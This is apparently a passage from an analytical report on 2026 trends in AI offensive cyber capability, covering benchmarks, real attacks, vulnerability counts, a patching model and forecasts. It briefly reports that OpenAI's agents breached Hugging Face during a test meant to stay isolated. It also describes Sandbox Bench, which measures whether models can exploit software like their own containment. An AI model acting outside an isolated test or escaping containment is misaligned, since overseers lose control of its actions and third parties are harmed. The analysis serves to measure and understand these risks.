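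Epoch AI also allowed for tasks that no model could pass. ExploitGym's creators privately estimated that 60–70% of its flaws can be exploited with the main defences off, so Epoch AI treated 65% as the maximum score. Any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results.

The index had risen along a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line, and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with a 90% interval of 1 to 5 months. Neither model's interval includes zero, so statistical noise is unlikely to explain either lead.

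The size of the lead is less certain. Much of it came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges and Anthropic's smart-contract test. The first two appeared only in May and mostly covered recent models, so few results link their difficulty to that of older tests. The scores also mix single attempts with the best of 8 or 16. On the other hand, Epoch AI left out two results that would probably have raised Mythos Preview's position: its completion of Cooling Tower, for which AISI had published no average score, and Anthropic's latest exploit tests on real software.

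### Why the gain in discovery was unclear

Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering vulnerabilities in source code. The closest was a private Anthropic test in which models search open-source programs and try to exploit what they find. Claude Opus 4.8 caused a crash in 61.5% of cases, Mythos Preview in 76.7%, and Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, in 80%. These differences are much smaller than the gaps in finished exploits.

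The number of published vulnerabilities rose far more. Across 21 notable organisations, high- and critical-severity records exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. By June, according to Epoch AI's later count, notable organisations were publishing about 1,500 a month, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had given its partners free usage, and OpenAI had started a similar programme called Daybreak, so the search effort also rose. Epoch AI also took AISLE's results, and the fact that Mythos Preview found only one confirmed vulnerability in curl, as signs that earlier systems were already good at finding vulnerabilities.

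Firefox offers a slightly better comparison, because the software around the model improved before Mythos Preview arrived. *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* (Wiblin, 2026) estimates that Mozilla made about 25 security fixes a month in 2025 and about 65 in February and March, when it used a new scaffold with Opus 4.6. In April it made 423, including 271 from its work with Mythos Preview. Wiblin concludes that both the scaffold and the model made a large difference. This seems plausible, but nobody has published how much searching Mozilla did each month.

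Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview helped discovery mainly by producing fewer false positives and rating severity more accurately. The drop in false positives makes sense, because a model that can write an exploit can check its own findings. The claim about severity is harder to accept because reviewers and maintainers have downgraded so many of the model's ratings, although those downgrades don't show how it compares with earlier models.

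### What GPT-5.5 and the newer checkpoint change

About three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, AISI published similar results for GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. AISI later reported 3 completions for GPT-5.5 too. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on expert-level hacking challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

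Epoch AI found that both models were ahead of trend, so their matching results don't prove that Anthropic had exaggerated, although some people took them as proof. A second company's result also makes it less likely that the jump came from a measurement error or from something peculiar to Anthropic's training. AISI saw the gains as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, which would tend to reach several companies at about the same time.

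The comparison also used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that this checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. If the early checkpoint was about as capable as GPT-5.5, the two versions of Mythos Preview were three or four months of ordinary progress apart. Gradual progress during training would still count as a trend break if it was much faster than the earlier trend.

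### The case that Mythos Preview was on trend

Several early sceptics relied on evidence poorly suited to measuring the jump. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* (2026), Newport pointed to the rise in CyberGym scores from 66.6% with Opus 4.6 to 83.1% with Mythos Preview, and called it "solid incremental progress". That was a fair reading of the test, but CyberGym only measures whether a model can trigger a crash, and scores were close to saturation, so it could not reveal a large advance in writing exploits.

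Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, guessed in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* (April 2026) that the model was "probably not as bad as they say", but he still called for government oversight. Soon afterwards, *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* (April 2026) objected that Anthropic had tested the model with sandboxing turned off, that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work in simplified conditions, and that the model was only incrementally better than its predecessors.

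The first objection was correct for the well-known Firefox test, but it became much weaker in May, when Mythos Preview often ran its own code on ExploitBench with V8's sandbox on. On the second objection, small models had recognised some of the publicised flaws, but they hadn't had to search for them. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* rated the best open-weight model it had tested as similar to Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, both released before Mythos Preview.

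The third objection depends on which ability we measure. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), cited a chart by the technology writer Ramez Naam in which Mythos Preview was not far off trend on Epoch AI's general index. That can be true even if the model was 7 months ahead on the cyber index a month later. Marcus also warned that METR's chart of software tasks requires only 50% success, and that models would look much weaker if it required 80% or 95%. This matters less for cyber tasks, because AISI's trend already uses an 80% standard and an attacker who can easily test each exploit doesn't need a reliable model.

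Naam's chart led to a further dispute over which trend to use. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* (April 2026) describes a remarkably clear trend line in Anthropic's own version of the general index, which Mythos Preview breaks above. Naam found that Mythos Preview was ahead of earlier Claude models but only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's models, which had previously led, and concluded that AI as a whole had not accelerated. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether this comparison was meaningful.

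Mowshowitz thinks it does, but still prefers to compare Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models. Those models had weaknesses that lowered their scores on the index, and Mythos Preview probably shares them. If it scores well despite them, forecasters should expect more from later Claude models. This dispute matters less for cyber ability, because Epoch AI's cyber trend includes models from several companies and Mythos Preview was still ahead of it.

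The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Mowshowitz quotes, made a different argument for continuity. Scores on Cybench, a set of hacking competition tasks, had risen from 17% to 100% over eighteen months, so people had already been watching models improve. Alexander adds that any gradual improvement can look sudden on a sufficiently crude test, which describes a threshold effect well. But we can't use Cybench to judge whether Mythos Preview was also ahead of trend, because scores can't exceed 100%.

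### Size, training and spending

Mowshowitz's view is between the two sides. Mythos Preview was larger than the Opus models, and Anthropic had found a way to make the extra size useful. Given that size and the time since earlier models, its performance was roughly in line with the trend. But Mowshowitz says the renewed ability to build larger models was in effect a trend break itself, and that the model's cyber skills had also crossed a threshold where they became frightening.

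Model size helps explain the jump but doesn't make it any smaller for defenders, who face the best model that exists, whatever its size. The explanation matters more for forecasts. Suppose one increase in size gives six months of extra progress. If companies can do this only once, ability then grows at the old rate, six months ahead of the old trend. If they can do it every year, they make 18 months of progress every 12 months, and a doubling time of 4.7 months falls to about 3.1.

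We can't tell how much of the jump came from the model's size, because its training changed as well. Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to human research, with no significant help from AI, and says it has withheld the details because they are sensitive. If the attribution is right, the jump isn't evidence that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

Higher token limits during the tests are another possible cause. The Decoder reports that no model in AISI's study solved The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so tests with a lower limit would not have shown the jump on that range. However, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also substantially exceeded AISI's time-horizon trend, where every model had the same limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Higher token limits therefore can't explain the whole jump, although larger models usually use more computing power per token.

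Extra spending is an unlikely explanation for Astra's performance. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out how a program functions without its source code, Astra solved 99.2% of tasks within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about a quarter as many output tokens. OpenAI's system card also gives Irregular's estimate that, at the same price per token, each successful solution would cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol.

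### How large the steps were on different tests

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) added Sol to the cyber index in July and found that both Mythos and Sol were far above the earlier trend. It did not include an estimate of how many months ahead Sol was, and neither OpenAI nor Irregular gave such a figure for Astra in September.

We can still compare the steps roughly using odds, the share of successes divided by the share of failures. A rise from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds by four, and a rise from 80% to 94% multiplies them by about four again. Odds therefore reduce the distortion near the top of a scale, although they can't measure a step to 100%.

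| Test | Earlier model | Later model | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Opus 4.6: 67% or 74% | Mythos Preview: 83% | 2.5 or 1.7 |
| ExploitGym, May version | Opus 4.6: 1.7% | Mythos Preview: 17.5% | 12 |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Sol: 79.1% | Astra: 85.4% | 1.5 |
| ExploitGym, revised version | Sol: 30.3% | Astra: 42.4% | 1.7 |
| FrontierCyber | Sol: 15% | Astra: 38% | 3.5 |
| CyScenarioBench | Sol: 27% | Astra: 59% | 3.9 |
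| SRE-Bench, one attempt | Sol: 55.9% | Astra: 88.0% | 5.8 |
| Sandbox Bench | Sol: 1 of 22 | Astra: 10 of 22 | 17.5 |
| Irregular's evasion tests | Sol: 51% | Astra: 52% | 1.0 |

SEC-Bench Pro tests how well models find vulnerabilities in large JavaScript engines. Sandbox Bench is an internal OpenAI test in which a model must find and exploit flaws in software similar to what the company uses to contain its models. The revised ExploitGym has 869 tasks instead of 898, so Astra solved about 368.

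About two months separated the earlier and later models in every row. To estimate what steady growth would produce in that time, we can use the logistic curve from the time-horizon studies, in which

growth in odds = 2^(β × months / D)

for tasks of a given length. With a doubling time D of 4.7 months and β between 1 and 2, two months of ordinary progress would multiply the odds by 1.3 to 1.8. This is only a rough guide, because most benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, which makes the growth in odds look smaller.

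By this standard, Mythos Preview's gain on ExploitGym was far too large for steady growth, while its gain on CyberGym was on trend or somewhat above it. Astra's gains on SEC-Bench Pro and the revised ExploitGym were about what the earlier trend would produce in two months, but its gains on FrontierCyber, CyScenarioBench and SRE-Bench were well above that. Astra's largest gain was on Sandbox Bench, but the true figure could be much smaller because the benchmark has only 22 targets and Sol had only one success.

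In both cases, the steps were smaller on the tests closest to pure discovery than on most of the tests that required a finished attack. Astra's step on ExploitGym was an exception, as it was also small. In OpenAI's expert-led tests, Astra needed 29 hours to build a working attack on a browser that lacked some production defences, and 12 more to adapt it to the official release. OpenAI published no result for Sol on the same task, so these tests don't help to measure the step.

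Comparing Astra only with Sol also exaggerates how far the best available model advanced, because Mythos 5 had already scored 36.7% on CyScenarioBench in June, well above Sol's 27%. Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that scores from different companies are comparable. From Mythos 5 to Astra, the odds of success rose 2.5-fold in about three months, slightly more than the 1.6- to 2.4-fold rise that steady growth would have produced. From Mythos Preview's 29.2% in April to Astra's 59% in September, the odds rose 3.5-fold, within the 2.1- to 4.4-fold range for five months of steady growth.

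The best models may therefore have improved on this test at about the old rate since April, from a higher starting point. This makes Astra's large lead over Sol weaker evidence of a second break in the trend than it first appears, though ten scenarios are too few to rule out faster improvement.

### Which kinds of non-linear growth the record supports

The evidence for threshold effects is strong. Models went from almost never producing certain exploits to producing them often, and from never completing a cyber range to completing it every time. Partial scores and averages usually changed less. Strict pass marks and long chains of steps would produce this pattern even if the models' underlying ability grew smoothly.

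A threshold effect doesn't fully explain Mythos Preview's results. The model also led by a wide margin on ExploitBench's intermediate steps and scored above trend on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. AISI ranks the results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps it has seen since it began testing. Together, these results are moderately strong evidence of a trend break in exploit writing in April 2026. The best estimate is a lead of about seven months, but three months would also fit the data. The evidence of a break in discovery is weak.

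Steady exponential growth describes the period before April well, and may also describe the months since, starting from a higher level. Mythos Preview, Sol and Astra all scored above the old trend line, so a brief fluke is unlikely. Their results don't establish that the doubling time has shortened, because the tests differ and Astra's advance over the best earlier model was close to trend on CyScenarioBench. To find out, evaluators would need to run several more generations of models on one test that none of them saturates.

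None of these results bears on the remaining meaning, a tipping point in harm, because benchmarks don't measure real attacks or patching.

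## What real attacks and patching show so far

Attacks that use AI became noticeably more common in the autumn of 2026, but few of them needed abilities that only the year's best models had. Attackers mostly used cheap models and free tools to find weak passwords and exposed systems faster. The number of published vulnerabilities has risen sharply. Known exploitation has also risen, though sources differ on how much.

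### More attacks, but no new weaknesses

On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", scaffolds that developers built to help organisations test their own defences. Attackers connect these to cheap open models, or to commercial models through illegal resellers. The frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run against many targets at once.

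According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses exploited in these attacks was new, and the agents' tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes the usual targets as weak passwords and poorly protected interfaces between programs, rather than memory errors or known but unpatched flaws. An agent attacking the shop would probably try to guess the administrator's password before looking at the picture program.

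The timing suggests that a new scaffold mattered more than a new model. Artex, the scaffold that now gets the most attention, appeared on GitHub in July, and attackers were using it by August, according to IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026). They most often connected it to Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's. Going by AISI's July comparison, attackers could combine a free scaffold with a free model about as capable as the previous winter's leading models.

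It is hard to tell how large the rise is, because the NCSC's annual figures end in August, just before it began. In that year the agency received 1,831 reports, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) gives the corresponding figures for the year before as 1,727, 429 and 204. If the agency classified incidents the same way in both years, nationally significant incidents fell by 61%, even though Mythos Preview and its rivals appeared during the second year. The NCSC also says the frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, so defenders may notice a larger share of these attacks than of quieter attacks by humans.

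### The best-documented incidents

Attackers were using AI agents before these frameworks appeared. Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign in November 2025 and gave it the maximum score of 100 on its risk scale. The company attributes the score more to the scaffold, which automatically linked the stages of the attack, than to the techniques.

In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. Google's evidence included a made-up severity score in the code. The criminals planned a mass attack, but their own mistakes probably interfered with it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). This case is evidence that AI can help criminals produce a zero-day exploit, but not that such exploits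 had become common.

OpenAI's agents caused the July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards for a security test that was supposed to stay isolated. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that the breach took hours, while a person would probably have needed weeks. The breach shows that leading models can get into a real company's systems, although no criminal was involved.

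Most of the large incidents since then involved Artex. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) lists several:

- In October, a China-aligned group attacked customers of ConnectWise, an IT management company. It tried to enter more than 2,250 customer environments and got into at least 162.
- A Chinese espionage group targeted more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and compromised at least nine.
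- South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, in which they stole about 8.2 million records.
- An attacker combined Artex with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against three South Korean banks and exposed the data of about 67,000 people.

The known success rates in the first two campaigns are only about 7% and 4%, though the true rates may be higher because investigators may not have found every victim. Even at these rates, an attacker who can try thousands of targets with little effort can do a lot of harm. Many victims were also easy targets. IBTimes Australia reports that the South Korean institutions lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication.

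Attackers also used Artex against the European Commission, disrupting its personnel and medical reimbursement systems for ten days, according to TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools*. Investigators had not established whether the attackers stole data. The same article reports that the company Censys found about 1,500 copies of Artex online. Only about 10% were running alongside another tool common in cyberattacks. Some of the rest may belong to legitimate testers, so the number of copies is a poor estimate of the number of attackers.

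### What AI agents let novices do

Artex's success could mean that people without hacking skills can now carry out attacks. RAND, a US research organisation, has partly tested this. In its first study, novices and more technical users had eight hours to solve capture-the-flag challenges with help from the best chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges.

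In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) returned to the same challenges with Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

The researchers concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do this. That seems likely for these challenges, but the people in the second test were the researchers themselves, not novices. The comparison also changed two things at once, because the models were newer and could act on their own instead of advising a person. Much of the gain may have come from no longer needing a person to understand the chatbot's advice and carry it out correctly.

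For these challenges, the change looks like a threshold effect. Within about eight months, users went from almost never solving the hard ones to solving all of them. But in a real attack, a novice would still need to choose a target, avoid detection and profit from the access. The challenges also had no active defenders, which Sperisen and colleagues recommend including in future tests.

### Published vulnerabilities

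If AI has changed how many flaws people find, the number of new CVE records should reflect that. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new records for 2026 by 13 November, and that the tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning. The total for all of 2025 was 48,150.

This is well above the earlier trend. Annual submissions to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). That is about 29% a year, and at that rate 2026 would have ended with about 62,000 records. Most of the rise came during the year, as monthly records rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*.

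Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Only 442 records, about 0.5%, list Anthropic as the finder, so the rest of the AI-driven growth must come from many other researchers and companies.

Some of the increase comes from changes in cataloguing. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, according to the public scoreboard Zero Day Clock. GitHub and VulnCheck have also added old records that were missing from the CVE list, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). Automatic numbering inflates the total further. ilSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* reports about 5,000 entries for the Linux kernel since January 2025 and says Google saw no exploited zero-days among them.

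Other problems make the list too short. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) explains that cloud companies often fix flaws on their own servers without requesting a CVE number. The count also depends on how many people are available to check and publish reports, so it can dip when they go on holiday. Severity has become harder to compare because in April the NVD stopped analysing every new record in detail. It still lists all of them, so the total isn't affected.

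### How many flaws attackers exploit

Google's threat researchers saw attackers exploit 141 vulnerabilities between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's broader catalogue gained 884 exploited flaws in 2025 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026) and 1,363 in 2026 by mid-November (Clubic, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, 2026).

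| Who counted | Exploited flaws per month in 2025 | Exploited flaws per month in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 10.6 | 17.6 (January to August) |
| VulnCheck | 74 | About 83 (January to June), about 195 (July to mid-November) |

CISA's catalogue, by contrast, showed no rise by July, according to Business Standard.

The jump in VulnCheck's figures fits the NCSC's account of the autumn. Zero Day Clock, which combines several catalogues including VulnCheck's, had counted 674 exploited flaws from January to August. If the two totals are comparable, about half of the year's additions came after August. But cataloguers could also have produced the jump by searching old reports or adding many entries at once, because each entry records when someone listed the flaw, not when attackers first used it.

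Known flaws (N-days) account for most of the growth in Google's data. Exploited zero-days rose from 8 to 11 a month. If the other exploited flaws were all N-days, those rose from about 2.5 to 7 a month. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI to study patches and write exploits for N-days. The numbers are small, so one busy group of attackers could change them a lot. Google also warns that its zero-day counts change as it discovers past incidents.

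VulnCheck says the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. At a steady share, the number of exploited vulnerabilities still doubles if the number of published vulnerabilities doubles. The share may have fallen, since dividing VulnCheck's 884 exploited vulnerabilities by the 48,150 records of 2025 gives 1.8%. Zero Day Clock never divides one count by the other, because changes in who can issue CVE numbers affect only the number of published vulnerabilities. Google's share is 0.23%, about a sixth of VulnCheck's, so the result also depends heavily on the standard of evidence for exploitation.

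Flaws found with AI don't seem unusually likely to be exploited. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 that VulnCheck examined in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. The 14 included one of the 126 published flaws from Project Glasswing. Many of these flaws were new, though, and attackers may exploit more of them later.

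### How soon exploitation follows disclosure

Measurements of this delay differ even more. *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old* (Heaton, 2026) used CISA's catalogue, and VulnCheck used its own. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a study of the third quarter of 2026 by the security company Rapid7. Business Standard quotes an estimate from another security company, Recorded Future.

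| Who measured | Time from disclosure to exploitation |
|---|---|
| Heaton | Median of 242 days |
| VulnCheck | Median of 120 days in 2025, 80 days in the first half of 2026 |
| Rapid7 | Within a week in 71% of cases |
| Recorded Future | Average of 72 hours in 2025, 24 hours in 2026 |

The figures can differ this much because they cover different flaws. Of Heaton's 1,732 flaws, 45% entered CISA's catalogue more than a year after publication. A study of recent flaws misses such cases. Suppose attackers exploit half of the flaws they choose within ten days and the other half after 400 days. A study limited to flaws published in the past six months would include only the fast half, and its readers would conclude that attackers never take more than ten days.

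A surge in new flaws can also shorten the median even if no attacker gets faster. If attackers each year exploit 100 flaws within a month of publication and 100 older ones, half of the cases are fast. If the number of new flaws doubles and attackers exploit the same share of them within a month, 200 of the 300 cases are fast.

VulnCheck's data suggest that the quickest attacks had not become much more common by June. The share of exploited flaws that attackers had used on or before the day of publication fell from about 29% to 23%. Because the catalogue was growing, the number fell only slightly, from roughly 128 per half-year to 117. The number exploited within 31 days held steady at about 200. The drop in the median delay therefore came mainly from flaws that had been public for more than a month, so it matters less to people who patch promptly. VulnCheck has measured an even shorter delay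 since the summer.

A CVE record's publication date can also be misleading. VulnCheck's Garrity notes that some flaws are disclosed in a public notice but get a CVE record only after attackers have exploited them. An analyst who relies on the CVE date will mistake these N-days for zero-days.

### The race between exploiting and patching

Defenders who fix more flaws also give attackers more patches to study. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* reports that attackers now use AI frameworks to scan software updates continuously, work out what changed and build an attack without human help. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports that Google's researchers linked one such framework to attacks on French websites.

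Attackers can also race to exploit flaws that defenders find with AI. An AI research agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more did so within a week, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). After VulnCheck published flaws in a refrigeration controller used by supermarkets, its decoy systems recorded the first attempted attack 1 hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the NVD.

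Attackers can then hit many targets at once. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign against newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut print-management software. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents, ran commands on the first victim's system in under four hours, and compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries.

Defenders now have more fixes to install. Oracle's July update fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities, up from 309 a year earlier. A Chrome update fixed 433, up from 11, and Google found 401 of the 433 itself. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates (The Record, *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*). CISA dropped its fixed patching deadlines in June and now tells organisations to start with flaws that attackers are using and machines exposed to the internet.

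This kind of sorting may keep the work manageable. In June, before the autumn rise in attacks, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, found that the share of flaws needing fast action had stayed steady. It expected the workload to roughly double for software maintainers but stay steady for teams that patch live systems.

### A model of attackers, discovery and patching

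In October 2026, Cosandal and colleagues published a model of this race, which they call a queue of branching processes. The queue consists of flaws waiting for a patch, and the branching process is the number of attackers, which can grow like an epidemic because each attacker may draw in others.

New flaws appear at rate γ. Defenders discover each one at rate δ, and then patch them one at a time, in order of discovery, at rate μ. Waiting and patching together take an average of

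1 / (μ − γ)

so delays grow quickly as the queue nears its capacity. If a team can patch 100 flaws a month and 90 arrive, each takes about three days on average. If 99 arrive, each takes a month. A 10% rise in flaws has made the delay ten times as long.

Meanwhile, attackers find each flaw independently at rate λ0, and each active attacker draws in others at rate λ. An attacker exploits the flaw at rate θ and then leaves. The attackers' net growth rate is κ = λ − θ, and the expected number of active attackers at time t after the flaw appears is

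n(t) = (λ0 / κ) × (e^(κt) − 1)

The model predicts how many times, on average, attackers exploit a flaw before defenders patch it. This number is finite only if

κ < δ and κ < μ − γ

The chance that defenders still haven't found a flaw after time t falls as e^(−δt), while the number of attackers grows as e^(κt). If κ is larger than δ, the attackers multiply faster than long delays become rare. A few flaws that go unnoticed for a very long time then make the average number of attacks per flaw infinite, although most flaws attract only a limited number. The same reasoning applies to delays in patching.

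When both conditions hold, the expected number of exploits per flaw is

D = (θλ0 / κ) × [(g − 1) / κ − 1 / (μ − γ) − 1 / δ]

where g = δ(μ − γ) / [(μ − γ − κ)(δ − κ)]. In the researchers' example, γ is 0.8, μ is 1, δ and θ are 0.25, and λ and λ0 are 0.4. That makes g equal to 10 and D equal to 34.

Cosandal and colleagues then doubled the rates at which attackers find flaws and draw in other attackers, and the rates at which defenders discover and patch flaws. The first two rows of the table give their results, and the last two show what their formula gives under different assumptions.

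| What doubles | Attacker growth (κ) | Discovery (δ) | Effective patching (μ − γ) | Expected exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| λ, λ0, δ and μ | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | Unbounded |
| The same rates and θ | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | About 7 |
| Every rate, including γ | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 34 |

In the second row, attackers overtake discovery because their net growth rises almost fourfold, while discovery only doubles. Their net growth rises this much because the researchers kept θ fixed, so AI draws in more attackers but doesn't make each one finish and leave sooner. If attackers also finish twice as fast, expected exploits fall from 34 to about 7. If every rate doubles, the same events happen in half the time. An equal speed-up can therefore make unbounded risk possible, but doesn't generally cause it.

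The assumption that attackers leave after one exploit is doubtful, because an attacker who has robbed one shop can use the same exploit on the next. The model also has no limit on the number of attackers or victims, but a real program has a finite number of users, so "unbounded" is best read as "very large". In a second version, in which attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw, the expected number of exploits is always finite.

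The model also assumes that a patch ends all attacks at once, which is too optimistic for defenders because real users may take months to install it. Its assumption that attacks never alert defenders to a flaw is too pessimistic, since they often do in practice. The model describes a steady state, which is a poor fit for 2026, when AI was exposing years of accumulated flaws. The researchers chose the rates for illustration instead of estimating them from data.

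If defenders split a fixed amount of effort between discovery and patching, the number of exploits is lowest when δ equals μ − γ, because the slower step determines how long attackers have. This result is useful even without reliable numbers. The large backlogs of AI-found flaws suggest that patching was the slower step for many open-source projects in 2026. If so, more patching would help them much more than more discovery.

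### Whether growing investment eventually favours defenders

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that increasing investment by both attackers and defenders can favour attack at first and defence later. The earlier calculation of how many flaws only attackers find follows the same pattern, since better searching helped attackers only until each side had found half of the flaws.

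This view is more hopeful than the queue model, but the two are compatible. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider how much each side invests, while Cosandal and colleagues consider how fast each step happens. Defenders could find nearly every flaw before attackers do and still suffer more attacks if patches reach users too slowly.

Google's figures fit that possibility, since exploitation of known flaws grew much more than exploitation of zero-days. They would also fit an undetected rise in zero-day attacks. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam considers this less likely because so many researchers now use AI to look for the same flaws.

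## What forecasters predicted and what current forecasts support

Most forecasts of AI's cyber ability published since early 2025 have predicted advances later than they happened, in one case by at least eight months. Forecasts of harm have mostly been right about the direction, but many are too vague to score. The capability forecasts probably went wrong for related reasons, so their repeated misses are weaker evidence about 2027 than they seem.

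### How people make these forecasts

The simplest forecasting method is to extend the curve of past test results over time to predict a future score or date. This assumes that whatever drove progress will continue. Anyone can turn a doubling time into a forecast this way, although AISI says its own curve isn't a forecast.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used a more careful version in February 2025 to forecast scores on Cybench's hacking-competition tasks. They worked in two steps. First they fitted a straight line to the Elo ratings of the best models over time. These ratings come from a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve from Elo to the benchmark score:

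Elo = c × date + d

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × Elo + b)))

Substituting the first equation into the second gives an S-shaped curve over time, on which the odds of success grow by the same factor every month. Using Elo as an intermediate step helps because almost every leading model has an Elo rating, while few had Cybench scores.

The forecast for January 2026 was 55% with a simple scaffold and 66% with the best publicly known methods. The central estimate for reaching 90% with the best methods was December 2026. On those estimates, the odds would rise from about 1.9 to 9 in eleven months, doubling every five months.

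Pimpale and colleagues chose their method by repeatedly fitting six candidates to older models and using them to predict the scores of newer ones. The Elo method's predictions were typically off by 9.5 percentage points. Only one candidate did better, and it needed benchmark results that many leading models lacked. But some of these tests involved predicting only two months ahead, so they were a poor guide to how accurate the method would be over a year or two.

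Expert judgement can draw on much more evidence, including secret intelligence, and can cover events that nobody has measured, but it is harder to check. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, at least uses the British government's fixed probability scale, on which "almost certain" means at least 95%, "highly likely" 80–90%, "likely" 55–75% and "unlikely" 25–35%. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) describes what attackers will probably gain within 6, 18 and 36 months, but gives no probabilities.

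Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus ask many people for probabilities on a precisely worded question, then combine the answers into one figure that changes as people revise their forecasts. Questions about cyberattacks are hard to word precisely. A question about "a major AI-enabled attack" needs a rule for what counts as major and a way to establish that the attackers used AI, which victims often can't tell.

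*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, is a scenario that tells one detailed story of how AI might develop. In the story, by February 2027 an AI company has a model that is only a little worse at hacking than the best humans, can run thousands of copies of it, and has decided not to release it to the public. Readers can compare the story with what actually happens, but it assigns no probability to its events.

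Risk models, finally, take a forecast or measurement of capability and estimate how much damage would follow.

### How the forecasts turned out

Some forecasts were remarks made outside formal studies. In late 2025 OpenAI said its models' cyber abilities were improving quickly and would keep improving. The best score on one set of hacking challenges had risen from 27% to 76% in a few months, and the company was planning as if each new model could reach its High level of cyber capability, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC warned that AI would reveal more weaknesses than organisations could sort through and fix, according to The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’*. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget.

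| Forecast | Date | Prediction | Result by early December 2026 |
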